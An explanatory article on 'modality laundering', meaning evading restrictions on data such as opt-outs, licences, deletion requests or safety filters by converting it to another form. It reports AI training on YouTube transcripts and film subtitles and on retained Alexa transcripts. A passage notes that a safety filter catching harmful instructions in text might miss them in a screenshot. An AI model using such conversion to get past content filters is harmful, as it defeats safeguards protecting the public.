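# Modality Laundering: Evading Restrictions on One Type of Data Through Data Derived in Another

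## What modality laundering is

Modality laundering means using a converted copy of data to do what a restriction on the original forbids. For example, a website may block AI companies from collecting its videos while another site hosts a transcript of them without such a block. A company that trains a language model on the transcript gets most of what the block withheld. The same thing can happen with licences, data deletion requests, and the filters that stop AI models from answering dangerous questions. Often nobody has clearly broken a rule, because the rule covered a different form of the material from the one people used.

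### Modality, conversion and derived data

A modality is the form data takes, such as text, image, audio or video, though researchers define the boundaries differently. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, defines a modality by how people perceive or express something, and arranges modalities on a spectrum from raw to abstract. A microphone's recording of speech is raw, and the language that software extracts from it is abstract. *What is Multimodality?* (2021) instead defines multimodality relative to the machine's task, calling a task multimodal when its inputs or outputs have different representations or consist of different basic units of information.

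The choice of definition matters in cases such as a photograph of a printed page. A person reads the same words in the photograph as in a text file, but a machine may extract very different data from the two, as *Survey of Action Recognition, Spotting and Spatio-Temporal Localization in Soccer* (2023) points out in comparing the definitions. Software enforces many restrictions on data, and software that checks typed characters may miss the same words stored as pixels. So it makes sense to count text and a picture of text as two modalities.

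Conversion is any step that turns data in one modality or form into another. It produces derived data, which can be a transcript, a caption, a translation, a summary, a synthetic voice track, a rewrite, or new text that a model generates from a source. Modality laundering means using derived data in one modality to do what a restriction on the original modality forbids.

The definition does not include motive, although the word "laundering" suggests one, so intent needs separate evidence in each case. The definition also leaves open whether the practice is legal, because the restriction may be only a request or may legally cover only the original data.

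### Neighbouring terms

The phrase "modality laundering" has no established use in machine learning or law. The closest term, "data laundering", has several established uses. The oldest is in cybercrime, where it means hiding or faking the origin of stolen data so that a buyer can use it openly. The law firm KG Legal repeats that definition in an undated note and mentions, under the same heading, tools that turn text into images or video, but does not treat the change of form as a separate problem.

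The writer Andy Baio applied the phrase to AI in 2022. He complained that technology companies leave the collection of data, and sometimes the training of models, to universities and nonprofits. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *AI data laundering*, he argued that this outsourcing lets corporations "avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He was writing about Make-A-Video, a Meta system that generates video from text. Meta had trained it partly on 10.7 million watermarked clips scraped from the stock library Shutterstock. The clips stayed video throughout, so the laundering, if that is the right word, lay in who had collected them and for what stated purpose.

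Machine-learning researchers have since given the phrase a narrower, technical meaning. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, use it for a model provider that rewrites protected texts so as to keep their meaning, trains only on the rewrites, and can later claim never to have used the originals. Text goes in and text comes out, so this is conversion without a change of modality. (Two similar phrases concern other things entirely. *Data Laundering* (2024) is about inflating benchmark scores by distillation, that is, by training one model on the outputs of another, and "modality sabotage", from Zhang, Kim and colleagues' *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025), concerns how models reason over mixed inputs.)

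Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, use "copyright laundering" to mean training models on other models' outputs, in a chain, to make infringement impracticable to prove. A copyright plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the disputed output is substantially similar to it. Suppose a developer trains a model on novels, filters its outputs to remove obvious copying, trains a second model on what remains, and trains a third on the second's outputs. A novelist who sues over the third model can hardly trace her book through the chain, and may find no passage similar to her own. Mukherjee and Chang propose that once a court has found the first model's training infringing, any model principally derived from its outputs should carry a rebuttable presumption of taint. The later developer, who holds the records,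 would then have to show a clean lineage.

Copyright laundering in this sense obscures the link to the original data over several generations of synthetic data. Modality laundering can take a single step, and the link may remain obvious, as when a caption file matches the speech word for word. Both require a violation or restriction at the source. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, a first model that was trained lawfully passes on no taint. Likewise, transcribing a recording is not modality laundering if no restriction applied to the recording.

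Ordinary format-shifting uses the same tools as modality laundering and differs only in how the output is used. A speech-recognition program produces the same transcript for a deaf student as for a company assembling training data. A phone that reads a web page aloud turns text into audio without evading any restriction. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) classes translation, transcription and text-to-speech as "non-substantive changes" when a search engine applies them to the titles and excerpts it displays. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many internet standards. It does not have consensus yet, but the classification fits common sense.

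### Four kinds of restriction

An opt-out signal is a machine-readable request from a publisher that AI developers not train on its content. Many publishers rely on robots.txt, a file that lists which of a site's pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may and may not visit. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research* describes it as entirely voluntary, with damage to reputation as the only penalty. No single standard for opting out exists. A 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office, which the law firm CMS summarises in *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*, divides the technical methods into location-based ones, tied to particular web addresses, and asset-based ones, tied to the content itself.

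A licence is a permission with conditions. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) lists Creative Commons and the GNU General Public License among the usual licences for shared data. A dataset's licence may differ from its source terms, which are the conditions set by the website or model the content came from.

With a deletion request, a person asks whoever holds a piece of data to erase it. An unlearning request is a request for a developer to change a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence or knowledge of chosen data. People make unlearning requests because erasing a file does not change a model that has already learned from it.

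A safety filter blocks certain questions to a model or certain answers from it. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* lists constraints on a model's outputs separately from the removal of personal data before training. The two differ because a filter leaves the knowledge in the model and controls only whether users can get at it.

### What a restriction attaches to

For each of these restrictions, we can ask what it applies to and whether that remains after the data is converted. The table gives the expected answers for converting a video recording into a written transcript.

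| The restriction attaches to | Example | After transcription |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | A robots.txt rule for one folder of a site | Lapses for any copy at another address |
| A file | A preference in the video's metadata | Lapses unless someone copies it into the new file |
| A work's expression | A copyright licence | Holds while the wording stays close |
| Meaning | A filter on instructions for making weapons | Holds if the filter can process the new form |
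| A person | A request to delete personal data | Holds while the text identifies the person |
| A model's behaviour | A requirement that a model no longer reveal something | Depends on whether the developer's fix reaches the new form |

Internet engineers are now working on the top two rows. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, the companion to Keller and Thomson's draft, propose two ways for a publisher to state a preference about AI training. One is a line in robots.txt, which applies by path, and the other is a header that a server sends with a page or file, which covers the content of that one message. They also discuss embedding a preference inside the file so that it travels with the file. But plain text has no standard place for such metadata, so a preference embedded in a video is lost when the video becomes a plain-text transcript.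 A registry, which would store preferences in a database alongside identifiers for the content, might preserve the link.

Keller and Thomson define an "asset", the thing a preference applies to, as a digital file or stream. Their AI training category covers training any model that generates content in one or more modalities, but neither draft has a rule that extends a preference from a recording to its transcript. A publisher could argue that training on the transcript is a way of using the recording, and the wording neither confirms nor rules out that reading.

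### A lecture in five conversions

Suppose a university press puts a recorded lecture on its website and blocks all crawlers from the page. The block applies to the page's address. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a page that crawlers may not visit carries no usage preference. If the press only blocks crawling, it has therefore expressed no training preference that could apply to copies of the lecture elsewhere.

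The press then uploads the lecture to a video platform. The press's robots.txt file does not cover the platform's addresses, where the platform's own file and terms of service apply. The copyright in the lecture is unchanged, though the upload probably gives the platform a licence.

Next the platform's software writes automatic captions, which lose any preference recorded in the video's metadata. The platform's terms still bind whoever downloads the captions from it, and copyright very likely still applies, since captions repeat the lecturer's words almost verbatim. *PRAC3* notes that a YouTube creator sued OpenAI in 2024 over this sort of transcription. *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, warns that audio and transcripts often sit on the provider's systems, and that depending on the licence terms the provider may keep them indefinitely or train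 models on them. Deletion therefore gets harder, because a lecturer who gets the video erased may leave the text behind, possibly with a different company.

A dubbing service translates the captions and speaks them in a synthetic copy of the lecturer's voice. The translation still normally needs the copyright holder's permission, and copying the voice adds a new restriction tied to the lecturer as a person. Tools that recreate a voice raise the question of who may authorise the use of someone's likeness. Existing privacy frameworks do not fully address that question, according to *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The press might own every right in the recording and still have no right to clone the lecturer's voice. The voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok in a dispute of this kind, over the use of her voice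 in its text-to-speech feature.

A language model now condenses the lecture to a single page. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so the press's claim weakens as the model replaces the lecturer's sentences with its own. Keller and Thomson's draft also excludes generating summaries from its permission for search, which does cover a transcribed or translated excerpt. A contract could restrict more than copyright does. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies that buy AI transcription services to check whether derived data stays subject to the vendor's rights and how far a promise not to train on their data extends. Such a clause would bind the company that signed it, but generally not a stranger who found the summary online.

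In the last step, another model turns the summary into several hundred questions and answers for training. Perhaps no sentence of the lecture survives, and a reader could not tell where the question set came from. The press's opt-out was lost at an earlier step, and its copyright claim is weak at best. But the question set may carry a new restriction from the model's provider, which had nothing to do with the lecture. Most commercial providers of language models forbid customers to use the outputs to train competing models, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to check the generator's licence as carefully as the licence of any human data it replaces.

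Restrictions on meaning are the most likely to survive every conversion. If the lecture explained how to make a toxin, the questions may well teach the same thing, and a filter that recognises the subject in text should still catch them, though it might miss them in a screenshot. The summary of training content that developers publish in the EU may not help anyone trace the lecture. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for the summary includes the types of training content and their size per modality. A lecture that began as video would presumably be counted as text, and only the template's separate list of data sources could point back to the recording.

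### Why a conversion alone proves no evasion

Most of the steps in that example have harmless, useful versions. Captions let deaf viewers follow a lecture, a transcript makes it searchable, and dubbing brings it to people who do not know the language. Conversion is also a long-standing research subject. *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) lists translation between modalities as one of the five main challenges of its field.

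Some people would defend conversion even against an express opt-out. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* gave examples of who might reasonably ignore a preference: people with accessibility needs who want automated captions, a heritage organisation making its web archive easier to use, or a school supporting research. The August 2026 text drops these examples and leaves out of scope when ignoring a preference is justified. It neither endorses nor rejects the earlier reasons, so the deletion is hard to interpret.

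So even a million transcripts show only that someone converted data from one type to another. It is modality laundering only if a restriction on the original data forbade a certain use and someone put the derived data to that use. Accusing someone of doing this deliberately also requires evidence that they knew of the restriction, and preferably that they converted the data because of it.

### Kinds of evidence

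Press investigations are the most likely to reveal what companies did and what their staff knew, though they often depend on unnamed sources or leaked records. Regulators can demand internal documents, but their complaints remain allegations until a court rules on them or the company admits them. A court ruling settles what the law forbids on one set of facts in one country. Dataset audits trace licences from one dataset to the next as each is derived, and can count how often the terms are lost, but they usually don't reveal why. The texts of laws, standards and contracts are the best evidence of what a restriction attaches to, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone complies.

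Controlled experiments are the most direct evidence of how well filters, unlearning methods, watermarks and tests of what a model was trained on withstand conversion, because the researcher performs the conversion, knows what went in, and can measure how much of the protection is left. The results are specific to the models and conversions tested, and finding a weakness is not evidence that any company has exploited it.

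## Reported cases of video and film turned into training text

Between April and November 2024, journalists reported three cases in which AI companies trained language models on text derived from video or film. OpenAI reportedly transcribed YouTube videos itself. Other companies used two collections of subtitles, one from YouTube and one from films and television, that outsiders had compiled years earlier.

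### OpenAI's transcription of YouTube

*How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI*, a New York Times investigation (Metz et al., 2024), reports that OpenAI had run out of reputable English text to train on by late 2021. Its researchers had already used computer code from GitHub, databases of chess moves and homework assignments from the study site Quizlet. Staff discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos.

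OpenAI then built Whisper, a speech-recognition program. Six people told the reporters that the company made it to transcribe YouTube videos and podcasts. A team transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video, and the company used the text to train GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of the report. Two people said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped collect the videos.

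At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a million hours of continuous talk comes to about nine billion words. Metz puts the largest training sets of the time at up to three trillion words. The transcripts may therefore have been a small part of the training data, though natural conversation was presumably harder to find elsewhere.

YouTube's terms of service prohibited using its videos for applications "independent" of the platform and accessing them by automated means such as scrapers. Collecting a million hours of video by hand would be impractical, so the team seems to have broken the rule on automated access before it transcribed anything with Whisper. Transcription did not end the copyright in what the speakers said, but it made the rule on independent use hard to enforce, because a plain transcript may contain nothing that shows it came from YouTube.

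Some OpenAI employees discussed whether the project might break YouTube's rules, three people said. Staff knew they were in a legal grey area but believed that training on the videos was fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. This is the most direct evidence in any of the cases of what a company's staff were thinking. It suggests that they knew of the restriction, but not that they chose transcription to get around it. The sources said the motive was a shortage of text. GPT-4 learned language from text, so OpenAI would have needed transcripts even if YouTube had allowed the project.

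Brockman referred questions to OpenAI, which said, without confirming or denying the account, that it uses "numerous sources" of data and curates a unique dataset for each model.

Days before the Times published its report, Bloomberg asked YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, about Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Mohan said he had no firsthand knowledge of what OpenAI had used, but that YouTube's terms do not allow "things like transcripts or video bits to be downloaded", as quoted in The Star's *YouTube says OpenAI training Sora with its videos would break the rules* (2024). YouTube therefore already read its restriction as covering text as well as video. Mohan added that others may scrape a video's title and the name of its channel or creator because search engines need them, according to MediaPost's *YouTube CEO Warns OpenAI Against Using Its Data*.

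Five people told Metz and his colleagues that Google, which owns YouTube, had also transcribed YouTube videos to train its models. Two said that some Google employees knew what OpenAI was doing, and that the company didn't complain because that might draw attention to its own methods. A Google spokesman, Matt Bryant, said that the company did not know about OpenAI's practices and that it acts against unauthorised scraping when it has a clear legal or technical basis.

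Google said that its models "are trained on some YouTube content" and that its agreements with creators allow this. Its rules let it use YouTube data to develop new features for the video platform, but it was unclear whether they also covered a separate commercial product such as a chatbot. Geoffrey Lottenberg, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Times that the wording on transcripts was vague and that the question could end up in court.

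The account of OpenAI's project relies on sources the newspaper did not name. Several of them agreed on the main facts, so the story is unlikely to be invented, but outsiders cannot check the number of hours or read a transcript. The same investigation had better evidence about Meta because it obtained recordings of internal meetings. In these, managers discussed how the company had hired contractors in Africa to compile summaries of books, including copyrighted ones.

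### YouTube Subtitles

The evidence is much firmer for YouTube Subtitles, because anyone could download the dataset. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published it in 2020 as part of the Pile, a compilation of 22 text collections for training language models. In July 2024, Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* matched the subtitles to videos on YouTube and counted 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels, with 489 million words in all. The sources ranged from MIT, Khan Academy and the BBC to PewDiePie, one of the platform's biggest stars.

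Creators or YouTube's own software had already turned the speech into captions, so EleutherAI did not have to transcribe anything. Sid Black, whom Proof News describes as EleutherAI's founder, wrote a script that used 495 search terms to find videos, among them "quantum chromodynamics", "cake recipe" and "flat earth". The script downloaded the subtitles the same way a viewer's browser does. Many came with translations into languages such as Japanese, German and Arabic.

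Black's script relied on code that Jonas Depoix had written as a university student. Depoix said in an online discussion that YouTube had many ways to block the code but had not used them. A Google spokesman said that the company had acted over the years against unauthorised scraping. YouTube's terms of service still applied, but while the code still worked, the ban on automated access depended on people choosing to obey it.

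That ban applied to Black when he ran the script. It is much less clear whether it applied to the companies that later downloaded the Pile, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, relied on this in its reply. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic had used the Pile for Claude and said the dataset contained "a very small subset" of YouTube subtitles. She said YouTube's terms "cover direct use of its platform", which was "distinct from use of The Pile dataset", and referred questions about violations to the Pile's authors.

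This is a serious argument under contract law. It also shows how a restriction can stop working without anyone lifting it. One person collects the text, perhaps breaking the terms, and everyone who downloads it from that person can say they never agreed to any terms. But the argument doesn't apply to copyright, which a creator can assert against people with whom they have no contract.

Creators also could no longer delete their work completely. More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7 percent, were no longer on YouTube when Proof News checked, but their words were still in the dataset. At least one creator had erased their entire online presence. It is impossible to tell from the count alone who removed the other videos or why, because YouTube also takes videos down. The Pile is no longer on its official download site, but copies still circulate on file-sharing services, so even the dataset's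 publisher could no longer delete the text completely.

Apple, Nvidia, Bloomberg, the business-software company Salesforce and the data company Databricks all described training on the Pile in their own papers and posts. Apple used it for OpenELM, a language model released in April 2024. Salesforce told Proof News that it had built its model for "academic and research purposes" from a dataset that was "publicly available". The company later released the model to the public, who have downloaded it at least 86,000 times. Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Bloomberg, Databricks and EleutherAI did not respond.

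A company's own paper is about the best evidence of use available without access to its servers. Some doubt remains about the details because a developer can drop parts of a compilation before training. Proof News also could not list every user, since so many companies keep their data secret. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that the story was hardly new, as developers had been training on the Pile for years. EleutherAI had named the component in a research paper and published the code, which suggests it did not intend to hide where the data came from.

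### OpenSubtitles

The Pile also contained a larger set of film and television subtitles. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic downloaded it and reported in November 2024 that it held dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes (quoted in beSpacific's *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*). The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts* cites his finding that the set included every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016 and at least 616 episodes of *The Simpsons*.

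Discs typically store subtitles as pictures of text, which the player lays over the film. Users of the website OpenSubtitles.org extract subtitles from DVDs, Blu-ray discs and internet streams with optical character recognition, software that reads the letters in an image, and upload the resulting text files. These files lack the copy protection that commercial discs and streams usually have. According to Reisner, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles*, the site has more than nine million files in over 100 languages and dialects. AI developers then scraped the files in bulk.

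OpenSubtitles.org started in 2005 to give people subtitles for films they wanted to watch. Its early contributors were very unlikely to have been evading a restriction on AI training. Some may well have infringed copyright, but other people later decided to train language models on the subtitles.

For Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025), the reporter Andrew Deck searched the dataset for journalism. He found hundreds of documentaries and more than a thousand episodes of news programmes and documentary series, the oldest from 1964. They included 111 episodes of *Panorama*, the BBC's current affairs series. The BBC told him that using its content without permission to train AI was "against our terms of service and not in the public interest". It also said it had taken steps to stop OpenAI and Common Crawl, which archives web pages, from crawling its websites.

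Those steps could not have kept *Panorama* out of the Pile, regardless of when the BBC took them, because the subtitles were on someone else's site. The BBC website's terms also do not bind a person who extracts subtitles from a disc.

Copyright is more likely to carry over from film to text. According to Nieman Lab, the US Copyright Office and the courts have regularly treated subtitles and captions as derivative works, meaning new works based on existing ones, so a film's registration would probably cover them. Alex Gibney, a documentary director with over a dozen films in the dataset, accepted that a film is more than its script, "but it also is that". He often writes and narrates his own films, so the subtitles contain much of his prose almost word for word.

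The companies involved are largely the Pile's known users, including Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg, together with Meta and the chipmaker Cerebras. Bloomberg, itself a news publisher and broadcaster, declined to comment. The Atlantic put a search tool online, so filmmakers can look up a title themselves instead of trusting a reporter's source. But a match proves only that the dialogue was in the dataset. Measuring how much a model gained from subtitles would require training it with and without them and comparing the results. None of the three investigations could do this for subtitles or for Whisper's transcripts.

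### The companies' defence

The companies have argued broadly that the material was public and that training on it is fair use. They have mostly not defended transcription or the use of subtitles specifically.

Salesforce's remark about a "publicly available" dataset is one version of the first argument. Apple made another in 2026, when creators sued it over YouTube videos used to train a video generator. *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit* (Chawake, 2026) reports Apple's position that access to the videos was never restricted. But the creators may proceed with their claim, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

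This argument has some merit, since YouTube sends captions to any browser that requests them, and creators put videos there so that people will find them. Rachel Antell of the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, told Nieman Lab that the only guaranteed protection was to keep a work and its scripts offline, which she thought could be a great cultural loss. But being free to watch a video is different from having a licence to copy it. A dataset also preserves whatever was public when it was collected, so a company might have trained on the captions of a video that was public in 2020 but had since been gone for years.

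The fair use argument is broader. If it succeeds, the conversion hardly matters to copyright, because a company could have trained on the original too. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against authors suing over their books, argues that pretraining extracts statistical patterns of language that nobody owns, and does so for a purpose entirely different from the one for which authors write. Publishers in the same litigation answer that this is unlicensed copying that produces competing products, according to Hendrix's summary of the two sides in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The judge had not decided the question by mid-November 2026.

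A fair use win for OpenAI would probably extend to transcripts, since the argument does not depend on how the text was produced. It would not settle whether anyone broke YouTube's terms, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and breach of contract is a separate matter.

### What has come out since

Court disclosure has done little to settle publicly whether the Times was right about Whisper. In its memorandum, which concerns seven models including GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated works. When it describes how it builds a training dataset, it refers to text from the internet but doesn't mention transcribed video. This is weak evidence either way, because the case is about books and OpenAI had no reason to volunteer anything about YouTube.

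Redactions also hide a good part of what each side considers its strongest material in the September 2026 filings, PPC Land reports. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to give portions of Brockman's journal to the newspapers and authors suing it. The Times's sources placed Brockman at the centre of the transcription project, but the order came in a dispute over books and articles, so it does not indicate that the journal discusses video.

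In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data for their articles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they based the accusation on an OpenAI employee's deposition, most of which is redacted in the public documents. If the publishers are right, OpenAI may also be able to search that data for YouTube transcripts. Such a search would most likely happen in the separate suit that YouTube creators brought over transcripts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) still listed that suit at the end of August.

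### YouTube's third-party training setting

In December 2024 YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators choose which outside companies may train AI models on their videos. The setting is off by default, so creators who object don't have to do anything, as The Verge (2024) reported. The initial list had 18 companies, including OpenAI, Apple and Anthropic, according to BOOM's *YouTube Gives Creators Control Over Third-Party AI Training on Their Content*. Creators cannot use the setting to stop Google from training on their videos.

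A creator switches on the third-party training setting for a whole channel and either picks companies from a list or allows them all. Every other rights holder in a video must also agree. YouTube may then share the video with the chosen companies, but it arranges no payment and warns in *Your content & third-party training* that it cannot control what a third party does. Anyone can look up a video's setting without logging in, through a Google interface that takes the video's identification number and returns "all", "none" or a list of permitted companies. A change can take up to seven days to appear.

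It is unclear whether the setting covers captions. YouTube's explanation of what a creator permits refers to "content" and "videos" but does not mention captions or transcripts. Permission to train on a video would naturally include the words spoken in it, and a company that receives the file could transcribe it anyway. Where the setting is off, YouTube points to its general ban on unauthorised downloads and scraping, which Mohan reads as including transcripts. So a developer who takes captions straight from YouTube probably breaks the terms even if the setting does not cover captions.

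Permissions are harder to check for text that has already been copied off the platform. The permission setting is tied to a video's ID, so a developer can look it up only if the transcript still includes that ID. Otherwise, someone has to match the words to the video first, as Proof News did for YouTube Subtitles. The setting may no longer be available for the 12,000 videos that are no longer on YouTube.

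## Regulators' findings on recordings deleted and transcripts kept

In the YouTube cases, the words of deleted videos survived because outsiders had copied the captions. In May 2023 the US government alleged that Amazon itself kept the transcripts when customers of its voice assistant, Alexa, deleted their recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled, so no court tried the allegations.

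### Alexa's delete button

An Amazon Echo speaker starts recording when someone says "Alexa". Amazon saves the request as an audio file and a text file, and by default keeps both indefinitely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes what Amazon told customers about deleting them. The department brought the case for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

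Amazon told users on its privacy settings page that they controlled all their voice recordings and could delete them at any time, one by one or all at once. It directed parents to the same controls in a separate disclosure. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders.

A user who selected "delete recording" saw both the play button and the written text disappear. But until mid-2019, Amazon deleted only the audio and kept transcripts in what the complaint calls "residual data stores", where it could still use them to improve the product. Amazon used children's recordings and transcripts to refine Alexa's voice recognition and language processing, and they were valuable because children's speech differs from adults'. The complaint doesn't give the number of transcripts or name any model that Amazon trained on them after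 a deletion request.

The government had two main legal grounds for challenging the keeping of the transcripts. One was the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The government argued that a promise to delete "voice recordings" implicitly included the text, which is plausible because the text disappeared from the screen.

The other was the federal rule on children's online privacy, which lets parents have a child's personal information deleted. The rule covers audio of a child's voice and information about a child that a company combines with an identifier. Amazon stored the transcripts with identifiers linked to the child's profile, so they counted as personal information whether or not Amazon deleted the audio. Applying the rule to a transcript without an identifier would have been much harder.

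The complaint does not allege that Amazon made transcripts to get around deletion requests. Alexa produced the text when the user spoke, before any deletion request. Amazon also allegedly kept location data, in its original form, after users had tried to delete it. It found that problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. Amazon therefore seems more likely to have lost track of its copies than to have used text to hide data. If the allegations are right, keeping the transcripts was still modality laundering, because Amazon could use a child's words after a parent had asked it to delete them.

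### What Amazon said in 2019

In May 2019, after press reports that Amazon was keeping the text of deleted Alexa recordings, Senator Chris Coons (2019) wrote to the company that he was "very concerned" that users could not delete it. An Amazon spokesman replied that the company already deleted transcripts from its main Alexa systems and "many subsystems", and was working on the rest, according to Roll Call's *Why does Alexa save transcripts of user conversations?* (2019).

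In its formal answer that June, Amazon (2019) described an "ongoing effort" to remove transcripts from its other storage systems. It also acknowledged that it trained Alexa on transcripts and kept them tied to customers' accounts so that customers could see how Alexa had transcribed their speech. Together, these statements make it almost certain that some transcripts remained after their recordings were deleted, but they do not establish that Amazon trained Alexa on those transcripts.

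The letter also defended deliberately keeping some derived data. A customer who deletes the recording of a request for a recurring alarm still wants the alarm to go off, and Amazon needs a record of a grocery order. A rule that simply required companies to delete everything derived from a recording would therefore be unworkable. Coons objected that transcripts might still remain on some of Amazon's servers, as reported in Gizmodo's *Amazon Confirms It Keeps Alexa Transcripts You Can’t Delete*.

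Journalists and a senator had already exposed the basic practice when the FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information, around July 2019. The FTC presumably used its legal powers to obtain details that outsiders could not have found, such as the history of the location-data fault. The complaint also alleges that 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, and that about half of them had no business need for it.

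But a complaint is one side's selection of the evidence. To authorise a complaint, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. Officials also choose which companies to investigate, so we can't infer from a case against Amazon how often companies keep transcripts after deleting the audio.

### The Alexa order

A federal judge signed the settlement in July 2023. It includes a $25 million civil penalty, about 35 minutes of revenue for a company that took in more than $380 billion a year.

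The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) defines "Voice Information" as audio Alexa collects and "any related full-text transcripts". Amazon must delete both when a customer asks. The definition excludes messages the user sent to someone else and records that nobody can reasonably link to other personal information. Because it specifies "full-text" transcripts, it may not cover summaries and extracts. The duty is broader for children, because a parent can have Amazon delete all the personal information Alexa collected from the child. Amazon must also delete children's information from profiles inactive for 18 months, unless the parent asks to keep it.

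After deleting information, Amazon may not use it to create or improve a "Data Product", which the order defines as any model, derived data or other tool developed from such information. (The clause cites the wrong section for the deletion duties, apparently by mistake.) However, Amazon may keep using any product it created before it processed the deletion, so a speech model already trained on a child's transcript can stay in use.

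The FTC's order covers only data that customers ask Amazon to delete and the information in inactive child profiles. Some summaries make it sound stricter. For example, the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* says the FTC required Amazon to delete the data it used to train Alexa.

Verifying compliance depends largely on Amazon's own records. The company must log deletion requests and its responses, and a vice president must certify compliance every year for ten years. The FTC can demand documents and interview employees who agree.

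In the order, Amazon neither admits nor denies the allegations, but in a public statement it said "we disagree with the FTC's claims and deny violating the law". It added that customers could delete both recordings and transcripts, or choose not to have Amazon save them.

### Everalbum's face embeddings and models

The FTC had taken a harder line on models two years earlier, in its settlement with Everalbum, the developer of the photo storage app Ever. The app could group a user's photos by the faces in them. To do this, it converted each face into what the company described to users as "a string of numbers", according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*. These numbers, called a face embedding, are similar for photos of the same person, so software can compare faces without going back to the photos.

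The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they switched it on. For most users, the feature was on by default until April 2019, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to make four datasets for developing facial recognition. It used technology developed from one of these datasets in the app and in a product it sold to businesses, which never received the photos themselves.

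The company had also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it had not deleted any until at least October 2019.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists what Everalbum had to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- the face recognition data that it had created without users' express consent
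- the models and algorithms that it had developed, even partly, from users' photos.

The order's term for the third item is "Affected Work Product". As quoted by Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), it means models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. Under this definition, the FTC does not have to work out how much a model learned from any one person. The definition is also severe, since in principle Everalbum could have to delete a model trained mostly on other data because of a few photos.

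The argument for the remedy is that a model works just as well after its developer deletes the training photos, so deleting only the photos would let the company keep most of what it had gained. The JOLT Digest reported that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction". He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept their algorithms.

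The Alexa order did not go as far, although the FTC had not abandoned model deletion as a remedy. On the day it announced the Alexa case, it also announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home camera company. According to WilmerHale's summary, Ring had to delete older recordings, face embeddings, and models developed from reviewing those recordings. The Alexa order may have been narrower because that case was mainly about keeping data for too long, whereas Everalbum allegedly had no permission to use many of the photos for facial recognition. Alexa was also a much larger product, and deleting its speech models would have disrupted millions of households.

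Outsiders can hardly check whether a company has deleted a model, because the company could relabel it or use it to train a replacement. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. This case too ended without a trial, and the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. Machine unlearning could be a less drastic remedy than deleting a whole model, if it reliably removes the data's influence.

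### The right to erasure in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased on several grounds, such as when the data are no longer needed or were processed unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research. Personal data means information about an identifiable person in any form, so the right can apply to a transcript as well as a recording.

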